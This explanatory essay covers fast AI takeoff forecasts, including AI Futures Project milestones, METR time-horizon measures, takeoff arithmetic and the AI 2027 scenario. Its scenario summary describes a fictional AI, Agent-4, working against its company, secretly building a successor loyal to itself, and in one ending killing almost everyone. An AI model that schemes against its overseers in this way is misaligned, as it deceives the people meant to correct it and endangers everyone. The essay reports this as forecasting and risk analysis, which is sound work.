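# Fast AI takeoff forecasts: when AI might automate AI research and then most human industry

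## The stages of a takeoff forecast and how they are measured

An AI takeoff is the period between AI that can automate AI research and AI that is far better than people at nearly everything. A fast takeoff lasts about a year or less. Some forecasters think one is close. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, moved its forecasts to much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that AI will probably be able to do all AI research at some point in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that it will be able to do all office work before 2028. Their main reason for the change was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic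 is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to.

Critics object to different parts of the forecast. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accepts the direction of change but thinks the forecast is too confident. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he gives fully automated AI research in 2027 a somewhat less than even chance, because measurements of past progress are noisy and a small error in the estimated acceleration can move the date a long way. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models still fall short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and choosing what to research is one of the most open-ended tasks in research. Other sceptics accept the forecast capabilities but doubt that they will change the economy so quickly, because factories,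 offices and governments have usually taken decades to absorb a new technology. Outsiders also cannot check the estimate that had the largest effect on the forecast dates, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

### Why AI research comes first

In fast takeoff forecasts, AI replaces AI researchers, who are among the most highly trained people in the economy, before it replaces clerks. The argument for this order rests on how and where AI research is done. The research happens on computers, so automating it requires no robots. Much of it is also quick to test. A program passes its checks or fails them, and a small training run produces a score within hours or days. Such tests suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success and works best where a computer can check for success automatically. The work also takes place inside the companies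 that own the models, which have no customer to persuade and can use a new model before anyone else has it.

A laboratory in a race also has a strong motive to automate its own research before anyone else's work, because the results can quickly improve its next models. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) point out in *Takeoff Forecast* that a laboratory can use a better algorithm almost immediately to train a better model, whereas a better chip design has to wait for factories to produce it in quantity.

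The point about quick tests holds much better for some parts of research than for others. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the work into implementing experiments, which is mostly coding and running them, and selecting experiments, which includes having the ideas and interpreting the results. Their sequence begins with coding and then moves to the rest of research because code is plentiful and easy to grade, while good judgement about what to try next is scarce and hard to grade.

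In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any person at all such activities could design still better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Later writers tried to predict when human-level AI would arrive from the computing power of the brain, as the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes. The roboticist Hans Moravec said in 1988 that it would come by 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much computing it would take to train a brain-like system, and arrived at a median of 2050. Tom Davidson's 2023 model included the feedback Good had described, with AI speeding up its own development as it takes over a growing share of research tasks. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and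 colleagues, April 2025) presents this process as a story and gives a date for each stage.

### The stages

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder (AC) as AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. An AC need not beat people at every programming task, but it must be worth more to the company than all its human programmers together. Today's AI can often complete enormous software jobs when the result is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering) estimates that the jobs AI completes half the time are about twenty times longer in this category than on METR's standard tests. For tasks picked at random from inside AI companies, which an AC would have to handle, the estimate is two or three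 times shorter than on METR's tests.

A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do all of AI research without human researchers. Lifland and colleagues set the threshold at roughly the point where a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. AI already contributes to building new models. In February 2026, OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was instrumental in creating itself. But Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI capabilities, a routine part of METR's research, its staff found none of the designs useful.

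The definition of this stage has changed. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a SAR had to match the best human researcher while working 30 times faster, with 30 copies running for each human researcher at the company. The same multiples applied to the superhuman coder (SC), the coding stage that AC has since replaced. The newer definitions drop these multiples. A SAR date from 2025 therefore refers to a harder target than one from late 2026, and part of any difference between the two dates comes from the change in definition.

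Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the best human experts at nearly every kind of cognitive work, so it could automate office work. In the AI Futures Project's practical test, the system is introduced into the present-day world with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It must then be able to fully automate 95 per cent of the jobs that Americans can do remotely, though not necessarily all at once, since there may not be enough chips.

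In late 2025, language models drafted most of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. The models covered a large literature quickly and wrote usable prose, but they also cited papers that did not exist, and every coauthor ended up checking every reference. Those models are now a year old, but the example still illustrates the distance to a TED-AI, which would have to do the checking as well as the drafting.

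Superintelligence (ASI) is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In these models, "much better" means that the gap between the ASI and the best human is twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. If the median lawyer scored 100 on some scale of legal skill and the best lawyer 130, an ASI would score 190. The same rule, applied to AI research alone, defines an intermediate stage called the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). AI has surpassed the best humans at some narrow tasks, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did at the board game Go a decade ago, but not at virtually all cognitive tasks. In METR's November 2026 tests, for example, models still fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

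The last stage, automated physical industry, has no comparably exact threshold. It means AI and robots that run mines, factories and building sites, and make more robots and chips, with few or no people. Robots have welded car bodies for decades at stations that engineers laid out for them, but people still build the plant, rewire it for each new car model and repair unexpected breakdowns. The AI Futures Project does not simulate this stage. Lifland used his judgement to adjust his takeoff forecast for automated hardware production, so the numbers for this stage are much rougher than those for earlier ones.

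### The measures

Forecasters place these stages on a scale of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a laboratory trains its next model with three times as much compute, and its new algorithms need half as much compute for the same result, effective compute rises sixfold. The unit is convenient because it combines hardware and algorithmic progress in one number. But forecasters can't tell from the scale alone how much effective compute an AC or a SAR requires, so they also need some measure of what models can do.

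The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time the task took a person. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, it was nearly five hours, so the model should succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about that long. This does not mean that the model worked for five hours, or that it could replace someone for an afternoon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR reads a second figure off the same curve at 80 per cent success, which is always much shorter. The 80 per cent figure is the better guide to what a company can hand over without review.

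If time horizons double every four months, a five-hour horizon grows to forty hours in a year. It is harder to say how long a horizon an AC would need. In December 2025 Kokotajlo was unsure whether a month at 80 per cent reliability would be enough or whether it would take a hundred years. By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues doubted that any finite horizon need correspond to an AC, and preferred to work from labour uplift.

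Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. If a programmer with AI finishes in one week what would otherwise take two, the uplift is 2. Kokotajlo's August estimate for coding at AI companies was also 2, and he put the value at the AC stage at about 20. Unlike a time-horizon threshold, an uplift threshold has a clear meaning. But much of the evidence comes from researchers' own reports, and METR has found that people systematically overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

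The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI capabilities or algorithms improve because AI helps with the research. In *AI 2027* the fictional company OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, meaning that it makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier is smaller than labour uplift because research involves more than labour. If a ten-week project consists of four weeks of coding and six of waiting for experiments and interpreting them, making the coding a hundred times faster still leaves just over six weeks of work and waiting, a speedup of about 1.7. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a larger gain. They guess that coding a hundred times faster would speed up algorithmic progress about fivefold, in part because a laboratory that could produce code almost instantly could rearrange its projects to make use of it.

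Speed-up multipliers can also measure different things. The multiplier in *AI 2027* covers only algorithms, which the forecast treats as about half of AI progress, with growth in computing power making up the rest. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's assessment that AI is speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by a factor of 1.7. If computing power supplies half of that progress and grows no faster than before, algorithms must be improving 2.4 times as fast, since the average of 2.4 and 1 is 1.7. AI would have to multiply employees' productivity by more than 2.4 to produce that improvement, so the claim is much stronger than a 70 per cent gain in productivity.

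Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. If two laboratories each run a hundred experiments a month, and ten teach the researchers something useful in one laboratory but thirty do in the other, the second learns three times as much with the same computing power. Taste matters more as coding gets easier, because experiment compute, the computing power available for testing ideas, then becomes the scarce resource. In the AI Futures Model, taste is the main difference between an automated coder (AC) and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). It is also hard to train, because it may take months to find out whether a research decision was right, and there are few recorded examples to learn from.

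### How to read a date

The title of *AI 2027* misled many readers. A note added in November 2025 explained that 2027 had been its authors' most likely single year for human-level AI, and that their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving, were somewhat later. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. The median falls after the most likely year when much of the probability is spread over later years. Suppose a forecaster gives 25 per cent to 2027, 20 per cent to 2028, 15 per cent to 2029 and the remaining 40 per cent to later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the forecaster gives a 75 per cent chance to other years, and the total does not pass 50 per cent until 2029. Forecasts of AI nearly always have this lopsided shape, because an event can come only a little sooner than expected but may come much later. In August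 2026 Lifland's median for an automated coder (AC) was January 2030, with a 10th percentile two and a half years earlier and a 90th percentile four decades later.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in ordinary products and when it measurably changes productivity or employment. When American manufacturers adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades. The delay may be shorter for AI because software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Still, a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

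Surveys are less helpful here than they appear. In the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected every occupation to become fully automatable only by 2116. Much of this 69-year gap probably reflects the wording of the questions rather than the time a technology takes to spread. A machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job, and the second question was about when full automation would be possible, not when employers would adopt it.

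Most of these forecasts are conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and their August dates assumed that companies would go as fast as is technically feasible. They state these conditions openly, but other people often leave them out when repeating the dates. The conditions can change the probability a good deal. A forecaster might give a SAR in 2027 a 60 per cent chance if nobody slows down, and also think there is a one-in-four chance that governments or laboratories will slow development enough to rule it out. The forecaster's overall probability for 2027 is then 45 per cent.

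## The AI 2027 scenario, stage by stage

The best-known forerunner of *AI 2027* is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, shortly after leaving OpenAI. Training compute at the leading laboratories had been growing about threefold a year, and algorithms had been improving at a similar rate. Aschenbrenner extended both trends and concluded that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Hundreds of millions of copies might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He expected a US government project to take over the work in 2027 or 2028, and superintelligence by the end of the decade.

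Aschenbrenner's essays argue for a few broad dates, while *AI 2027*, published ten months later, describes events almost month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to be more readable. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. Millions read it, including US Vice President Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox. The scenario follows a single path, but the authors thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times slower or faster. On the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, they call April 2027, eight months before superintelligence arrives in the story, the last point that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction.

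### 2025 and 2026: unreliable agents, then automated coding

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In mid-2025, companies sell AI agents as personal assistants that can order a meal or add up a month's expenses, but the agents bungle too many tasks to become popular. Specialised coding agents do better. They take instructions through a company's chat system and sometimes save a programmer days of work, though the best cost hundreds of dollars a month.

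In late 2025 OpenBrain builds data centres that can train a model with 10^28 arithmetic operations, about 500 times as many as GPT-4 needed. It focuses on models that are good at AI research, since those will help it stay ahead of China and its American competitors. By early 2026 the first of them, Agent-1, has raised the company's progress multiplier to 1.5. Agent-1 solves well-specified coding problems extremely quickly but fails at long tasks, even simple ones such as finishing an unfamiliar video game. People get the most from it by dividing a day's work into small tasks.

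AI begins to affect jobs in late 2026, when OpenBrain releases a version of Agent-1 that costs a tenth as much as the original. Junior programmers struggle to find work, while people who can manage and check teams of AIs earn a great deal. The stock market rises 30 per cent over the year, and 10,000 people march against AI in Washington.

For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores, so its authors considered this part much better grounded than the rest. They later judged that events had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, according to the blog Second Thoughts. From 2027 onwards in the scenario, AI's own contribution to research speeds up these trends, and the authors had no past example of that to draw on.

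### 2027: from coder to superintelligence

Agent-2 arrives in January 2027 and triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. It is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments. Its research taste is weaker, about level with a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist, so each human researcher manages a team of AIs and supplies the judgement. OpenBrain does not release Agent-2, but Chinese spies steal it in February.

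Thousands of copies of Agent-2 then help OpenBrain make two algorithmic breakthroughs. One lets a model carry its reasoning forward as long lists of numbers instead of words, which could pass on over a thousand times more information at each step. The other is a training cycle called iterated distillation and amplification. OpenBrain uses a lot of computing power to get unusually good answers from a model, trains a new model to reach the same answers with less computing power, and then repeats the cycle with the new model.

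In the scenario, OpenBrain develops Agent-3, a superhuman coder, in March 2027. It runs 200,000 copies, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at thirty times human speed. This raises the progress multiplier only to 4, because the company still has to wait for its experiments and each extra coder adds less than the one before.

By June the multiplier on algorithmic progress is 10. Most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute usefully, although the best few still have better research taste than Agent-3. Without the remaining human help, research would slow by half. AI progress as a whole is only about five times faster than normal, because the other half of it comes from computing power, which grows no faster than before.

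In July, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-3 and is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Companies almost stop hiring programmers, and start-ups offer to replace workers in nearly every white-collar profession.

The superhuman AI researcher follows in August, with a multiplier of 25. Agent-4 arrives in September, and each copy is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, and the multiplier is also about 50. In effect, the company gains little from having so many copies, because they all compete for the same limited experiment compute.

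OpenBrain's safety team then finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, and in October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and *AI 2027* has a different ending for each decision.

### The two endings and the robot economy

Both endings of *AI 2027* describe how superintelligence reaches factories and building sites in 2028. Summaries often stop at the end of 2027 and leave this out.

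In the AI Futures Project's "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's. Agent-5 is a superintelligent AI researcher in November 2027 and superintelligent at everything by the end of the year. By mid-2028 it is publicly available and people are losing their jobs, but governments that rely on its advice compensate them so generously that few object.

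The United States and China also set up special economic zones, where the government waives ordinary regulation and AI plans production. Robots are scarce at first, so displaced workers build the factories, following detailed instructions that Agent-5 gives them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new production capacity is used to expand capacity further. By the end of 2028 the zones make a million robots a month, and by late 2029 human labour is useful in only a few niche industries. In mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its expansion.

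In the AI Futures Project's "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains a replacement, Safer-1, that reasons in readable English. This slows its research, since Agent-4 had reached a multiplier of 70 and Safer-1 reaches only 20. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make five rival companies sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. This raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 per cent. In February 2028 Safer-3 is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, and in April Safer-4 is superintelligent.

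The slowdown therefore delays superintelligence by about four months but does not delay the robots. In February 2028 OpenBrain starts converting car factories. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so AI 2027 estimates that a tenth of its car factories could make perhaps 100,000 robots a month. It projects a million a month by mid-2028, about half a year sooner than in the race ending. By 2029 robots are common, fusion power works, and many people live on a basic income.

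AI 2027 bases this growth on comparisons with other things that grow, not on a model. The world economy doubles about every twenty years, but a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, and AI 2027 suggests that a fully robotic economy might copy itself about as quickly. In the scenario, economic growth accelerates about thirtyfold over a few years, which would cut a doubling time of twenty years to eight months. The comparison is generous because a car factory buys its steel, chips and machine tools from other factories, while an economy that copies itself has to make those too.

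### What the story takes for granted

In 2027, OpenBrain has computing power equal to about ten million Nvidia H100 chips, a fifth of the world's supply for AI. In June it uses 6 per cent of this to run its automated researchers and 25 per cent for their experiments. This growth depends on continued investment and chip deliveries, and AI 2027's dates assume no wars, other large catastrophes or serious supply disruptions.

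The scenario depends more on algorithms. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander describes the sceptical view that a shortage of compute will hold back AI progress while slow factory construction and regulation hold back the economy, so that the whole process takes decades. *AI 2027* answers the first point by arguing that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently, and that about half of the progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms. The scenario also leaves plenty of room for further gains, since even Agent-4 needs about 4,000 times as much computation as a human brain to do comparable work. But an average rate of improvement can't be used to predict when a particular breakthrough will come, and the scenario needs breakthroughs like the two in March 2027 to arrive roughly on time. *AI 2027* allows that other methods might do the same job.

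Secrecy also affects the scenario's timing. OpenBrain never releases Agent-2, and it keeps Agent-3 in-house while the public waits until July for a weaker version. Only a small group inside the company and the government knows how far the research has gone. Most voters and members of Congress find out in October, when AI already does nearly all of the research. If the public had seen Agent-3 in March, the political fight over Agent-4 might have come half a year earlier, when stopping would have been easier. OpenBrain fails to keep its work secret from China, and the theft of Agent-2 gives American officials a reason to keep racing.

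The US government helps OpenBrain throughout the scenario. The President decides against nationalising the company, protects it from rivals who want regulation to slow it down, and tightens its security. In 2028 the government's help becomes essential because the robot factories need land, permits and exemptions from ordinary rules. China does much the same for its own leading company. If a government hesitated for a year, the research dates in the scenario would change little, but the factories could be delayed by the full year.

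### The takeoff arithmetic

In the scenario, AI goes from superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months. This timing comes from a separate forecast, in which Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the period into three gaps. They estimate how many years human researchers would need to cross each gap without AI's help and with a fixed supply of chips. They then divide each estimate by a progress multiplier, which rises as the AI improves.

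Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15 per cent chance that there is no gap between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher, because the first AI to master coding will also have mastered the rest of research. They give a 25 per cent chance that it only needs new training exercises, which people could build in about two years. They give a 30 per cent chance that those exercises would take much more compute than the coder did, and another 30 per cent chance that the AI lacks something more basic, such as the ability to learn from little data, which would require a scientific discovery. Either of these last two problems would take people about five years to solve. Excluding the case with no gap, their median estimate is four years.

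The coder speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 5, and the full researcher by a factor of 25. Four years of human research would take nearly ten months at a constant 5 and about two at a constant 25. In the forecast, the multiplier rises by the same proportion for each equal share of the work, reaching about 7.5 after the first human year of research, 11 after the second, 17 after the third and 25 at the end. The first human year takes 60 days, the second 40, the third 27 and the fourth 18, for a total of 145 days, or just under five months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median is 0.3 years, a little under four months, because it also includes the 15 per cent chance of no gap.

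The same method gives the other two gaps. The figures are Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians, and the dates are those of the story.

| Stage | Date in the story | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to next stage | Calendar years to next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 | 0.16 |
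| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | – | – |

People working without AI would need 118 years for all this. Each gap would take them about five times as long as the one before, but the multiplier grows at least as fast, so the calendar time never lengthens.

The 19-year figure is sensitive to its assumptions. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that it takes ten years of human research in total to automate a median researcher at a leading company, which is a quick estimate. They add five more years to get from there to the superhuman AI researcher, which is largely a guess. To allow for diminishing returns, they assume that equal jumps in ability require multiplying all past research by equal amounts. The first jump multiplies it by 1.5, from 10 years to 15. The next stage is two such jumps away, which takes the total to almost 34 years, 19 more than before. If the first jump took ten years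 instead of five, it would double the total to 20 years, and the next two jumps would double it twice more, to 80. The gap would then be 60 years instead of 19, and crossing it would take eleven months instead of less than four. The forecast includes both cases, and nothing observed so far rules out the slower one.

The multipliers are no more certain. To get the coder's multiplier of 5, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed the ways in which cheap coding would help and multiplied the gains together. The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they rejected as too high, so they relied on small surveys instead. In one, six AI safety researchers guessed how fast they would work with a tenth of the computing power. The median guess was 60 per cent of their usual speed, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered to 40 per cent because experiments matter more at the leading companies. Two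 estimates based on surveys came out at 26 and 24, so they chose 25. Halving all the multipliers would double the time everything takes.

Even if a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 per cent range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. The true range should be wider still, because their simulation treats the multipliers as known. They also asked professional forecasters at FutureSearch, who expected the first gap to take nearly seven months and the second a year.

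### Faults in the original timelines model

The takeoff forecast assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (2025), by Lifland and Jurkovic, argues for that date using two methods. The simpler one extends the trend in METR's time horizons. In March 2025 the best public model could do 15-minute tasks with 80 per cent reliability. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. Both put the horizon's doubling time at four and a half months.

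At that pace Lifland's target is sixteen doublings away, and AI reaches it in 2031. But Lifland gave equal weight to the possibility that each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the last. In that case AI reaches his target in the spring of 2028 and any target, however long, before 2029, because even infinitely many doublings would take only 45 months in total. The choice between the two curves moves the date by three years, even before counting any research speedup from AI. Lifland and Jurkovic's evidence for the faster curve was that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019 but every three and a half months since 2024, though they had few data points for the recent trend.

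Lifland trusted the second method more. It starts from a forecast of when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems, then adds time for what makes real work harder, such as huge codebases and the lack of automatic scoring. His median was December 2028 with this method and August 2027 with the first. The overall medians, which also allow for factors both methods left out, were 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch.

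Lifland and his colleagues have since conceded three faults in the model, each of which made the superhuman coder arrive too early.

The model left out diminishing returns. In practice, researchers make the easy improvements first and each later one takes more work, but in the simulation, if AI doubled the speed of software research, software improved twice as fast indefinitely. Lifland corrected this in May 2025, after suggestions from Peter Johnson. The correction moved the time-horizon method's median by 13 months and the other method's by eight. With several smaller changes, the medians became February 2029 and March 2030.

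The model also left out experiment compute and counted only labour as an input to research. The AI Futures Project estimates that including experiments delays the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder by about a year. The omission is odd because, in the scenario itself, a shortage of experiment compute holds back OpenBrain's automated researchers for most of 2027.

The third fault was a programming error in how the model estimated the multiplier for AI's effect on research speed between the present and the superhuman coder. Suppose the multiplier is 1.1 now and will be 8.5 at the end. Lifland and Jurkovic meant to interpolate only the part above 1, AI's extra contribution, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point. Their code interpolated the whole multiplier and produced 3.06, making AI's extra contribution at that point more than twice what they had intended. The error brought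 the median forward by about nine months.

When the project replaced the model in December 2025, the central estimate for the arrival of a superhuman coder, using Lifland's settings, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, which covers both the diminishing returns and the programming error. About one year each came from experiment compute, slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and various revised guesses, mostly about time horizons. By April 2026, the AI Futures Project was moving its dates earlier again (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

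## The AI Futures Model and its changing dates

For *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project used one calculation to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive and another to forecast how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. The AI Futures Model replaced both in December 2025 with one set of equations for the whole period. It follows a single leading company that divides its computing power in fixed proportions between training, experiments and automated coders.

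The equations form a loop. Coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments the company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each. What it learns improves its algorithms, which raises effective compute. The company's AI then has better coding skills and research taste, so the company can do more research in the next round. Meanwhile, improvements get harder to find, which slows the loop.

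### Automating coding, then taste

The first stage ends with an automated coder (AC). The AI Futures Project estimates when an AC will arrive by extending the trend in METR's time horizons to the horizon an AC would need. The model ties this trend to effective compute rather than calendar time, so horizons lengthen more slowly if investment slows or chips run short, and faster if AI speeds up research. The project also expects each doubling to be easier than the last, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. With Kokotajlo's settings, this assumption alone moves the AC from 2034 to 2029.

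As effective compute rises, AI can do a growing share of coding tasks. Adding automated coders has diminishing returns because they interfere with each other's work. Having a hundred times as many coders speeds up the work about as much as making each one ten times faster.

The second stage runs from the AC to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's research taste is when the AC arrives, and how quickly that taste improves. Lifland assumed that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much from an experiment as the median researcher. At first, AI replaces only the people with the worst taste, which hardly changes the company's average taste. After the AI passes the best people, the average rises as fast as the AI's taste improves.

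The model has 33 parameters, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Some come from data, such as the recent growth in time horizons. To estimate how quickly AI's research taste improves, the project looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other skills, which is indirect evidence at best. Other parameters are guesses, including the time horizon an AC needs and its research taste when it arrives. One is how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour, for which the project's 90 per cent range is 2 to 201 times the normal speed. The project runs the model many times with different parameter values, and the spread of the resulting dates is the forecast.

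METR's simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model has 8 parameters and deliberately conservative assumptions. It leaves out full coding automation and superhuman research taste, which produce the AI Futures Model's early dates. Its median date for automating more than 99 per cent of AI research is still late 2032. Forecasts of very capable AI in the early 2030s therefore don't depend on the most speculative parts of the AI Futures Model, though forecasts for the 2020s may depend on them.

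### When AI improves itself

In the third stage, AI does all the research. Some simulations go from SAR to superintelligence (ASI) in months. In others, progress stops accelerating, and ASI comes only once more computing power is available.

To see what separates the two, the project considers research taste alone, with no new chips and no further gains from coding. It checks whether each doubling of the progress multiplier takes more or less time than the last. Here b is the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one. If b is below 1, research taste alone is enough to make progress accelerate.

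The value of b depends on how fast taste improves and how fast research gets harder. With the median settings, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms improves the AI's taste by about 19 per cent (2^0.248 = 1.19), but the next doubling of efficiency requires about 24 per cent more research effort (2^0.315 = 1.24). Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes about 5 per cent longer than the last. Taste doubles after about four such doublings, so the 5 per cent delays compound and each doubling of taste takes about 20 per cent longer than the last. The formula is b = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or about 1.2.

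The model behind *AI 2027* implied a b of about 0.7. The table compares the two values, assuming the first doubling takes six months.

| Doubling | Total speedup | Months taken at b = 0.7 | Running total | Months taken at b = 1.2 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 4 | 4.2 | 10.2 | 7.2 | 13.2 |
| 3rd | 8 | 2.9 | 13.1 | 8.6 | 21.8 |
| 4th | 16 | 2.1 | 15.2 | 10.4 | 32.2 |
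| 5th | 32 | 1.4 | 16.6 | 12.4 | 44.6 |
| 10th | 1,024 | 0.2 | 19.4 | 31.0 | 155.8 |

A thousandfold speedup takes a year and a half in one case and thirteen years in the other. At 0.7, even infinitely many doublings would take only 20 months, although the full model includes limits to intelligence that eventually slow progress.

The median b is 1.2, but the simulations vary widely. In 38 per cent of them b is below 1, so the doublings speed up, and in 17 per cent it is below 0.7. Takeoff can still be fast when b is above 1, because in the full model the company keeps adding chips and its automated coders keep improving. Most of the change since *AI 2027* comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves.

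Simulations with early dates tend to have fast takeoffs. Among those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35 per cent have a lower b than *AI 2027* did. Kokotajlo was not sure that this link is real. If the AC comes late, companies will have built up enormous amounts of computing power by then, and the takeoff could be extremely fast.

### The December 2025 forecasts

Lifland and his co-authors treat the model's output as a starting point and adjust it by judgement. With Lifland's settings, the median date for an AC was late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly because his previous model had contained errors and this one probably did too, but also because a shortage of training data could slow progress. His final forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of an AC by mid-2027 and a 90 per cent chance by 2085.

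Lifland adjusted the takeoff forecast in the other direction. He raised the model's chance of going from AC to ASI within one year from 26 to 30 per cent, and within three years from 43 to 60 per cent. He raised the three-year figure much more because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research, hardware production and the wider economy. He thought that including these would make ASI within three years more likely, even when research taste alone does not make progress accelerate.

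Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AC was late 2029. He intuitively expected it sooner but mostly followed the model. He gave a 9 per cent chance of dramatic developments by the end of 2026 and a 6 per cent chance that human-level AI would still not exist in 2050.

### April and August 2026

The project has revised these dates three times. The AC medians below are each author's final judgement, not the raw output of the model.

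| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC in late 2029 | AC in mid-2032 | New model, with less speedup from AI before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 | Time horizons grew faster than expected |
| August 2026 | AC in November 2027 | AC in January 2030 | Coding uplift and revenue added as evidence |
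| November 2026 | SAR probably in 2027 | SAR probably in 2027 | METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models |

In December, Kokotajlo thought the time-horizon trend would probably slow within a year or two, because companies had recently been increasing their use of reinforcement learning very quickly and he didn't think they could keep that up. But the next models stayed on the fast trend. By April, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his to 4.5, according to the AI Futures Project.

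A change of this size has a large effect because an AC is many doublings away. Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks at 80 per cent reliability, and an AC needs to do tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. The task length must then double eleven times, which takes five years at 5.5 months per doubling but three years and eight months at 4 months per doubling.

Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80 per cent time horizon an AC would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a 4-month doubling time, this brings his forecast forward by another six months. Unlike the faster trend, which was measured, the lower requirement was his own judgement, based on one model.

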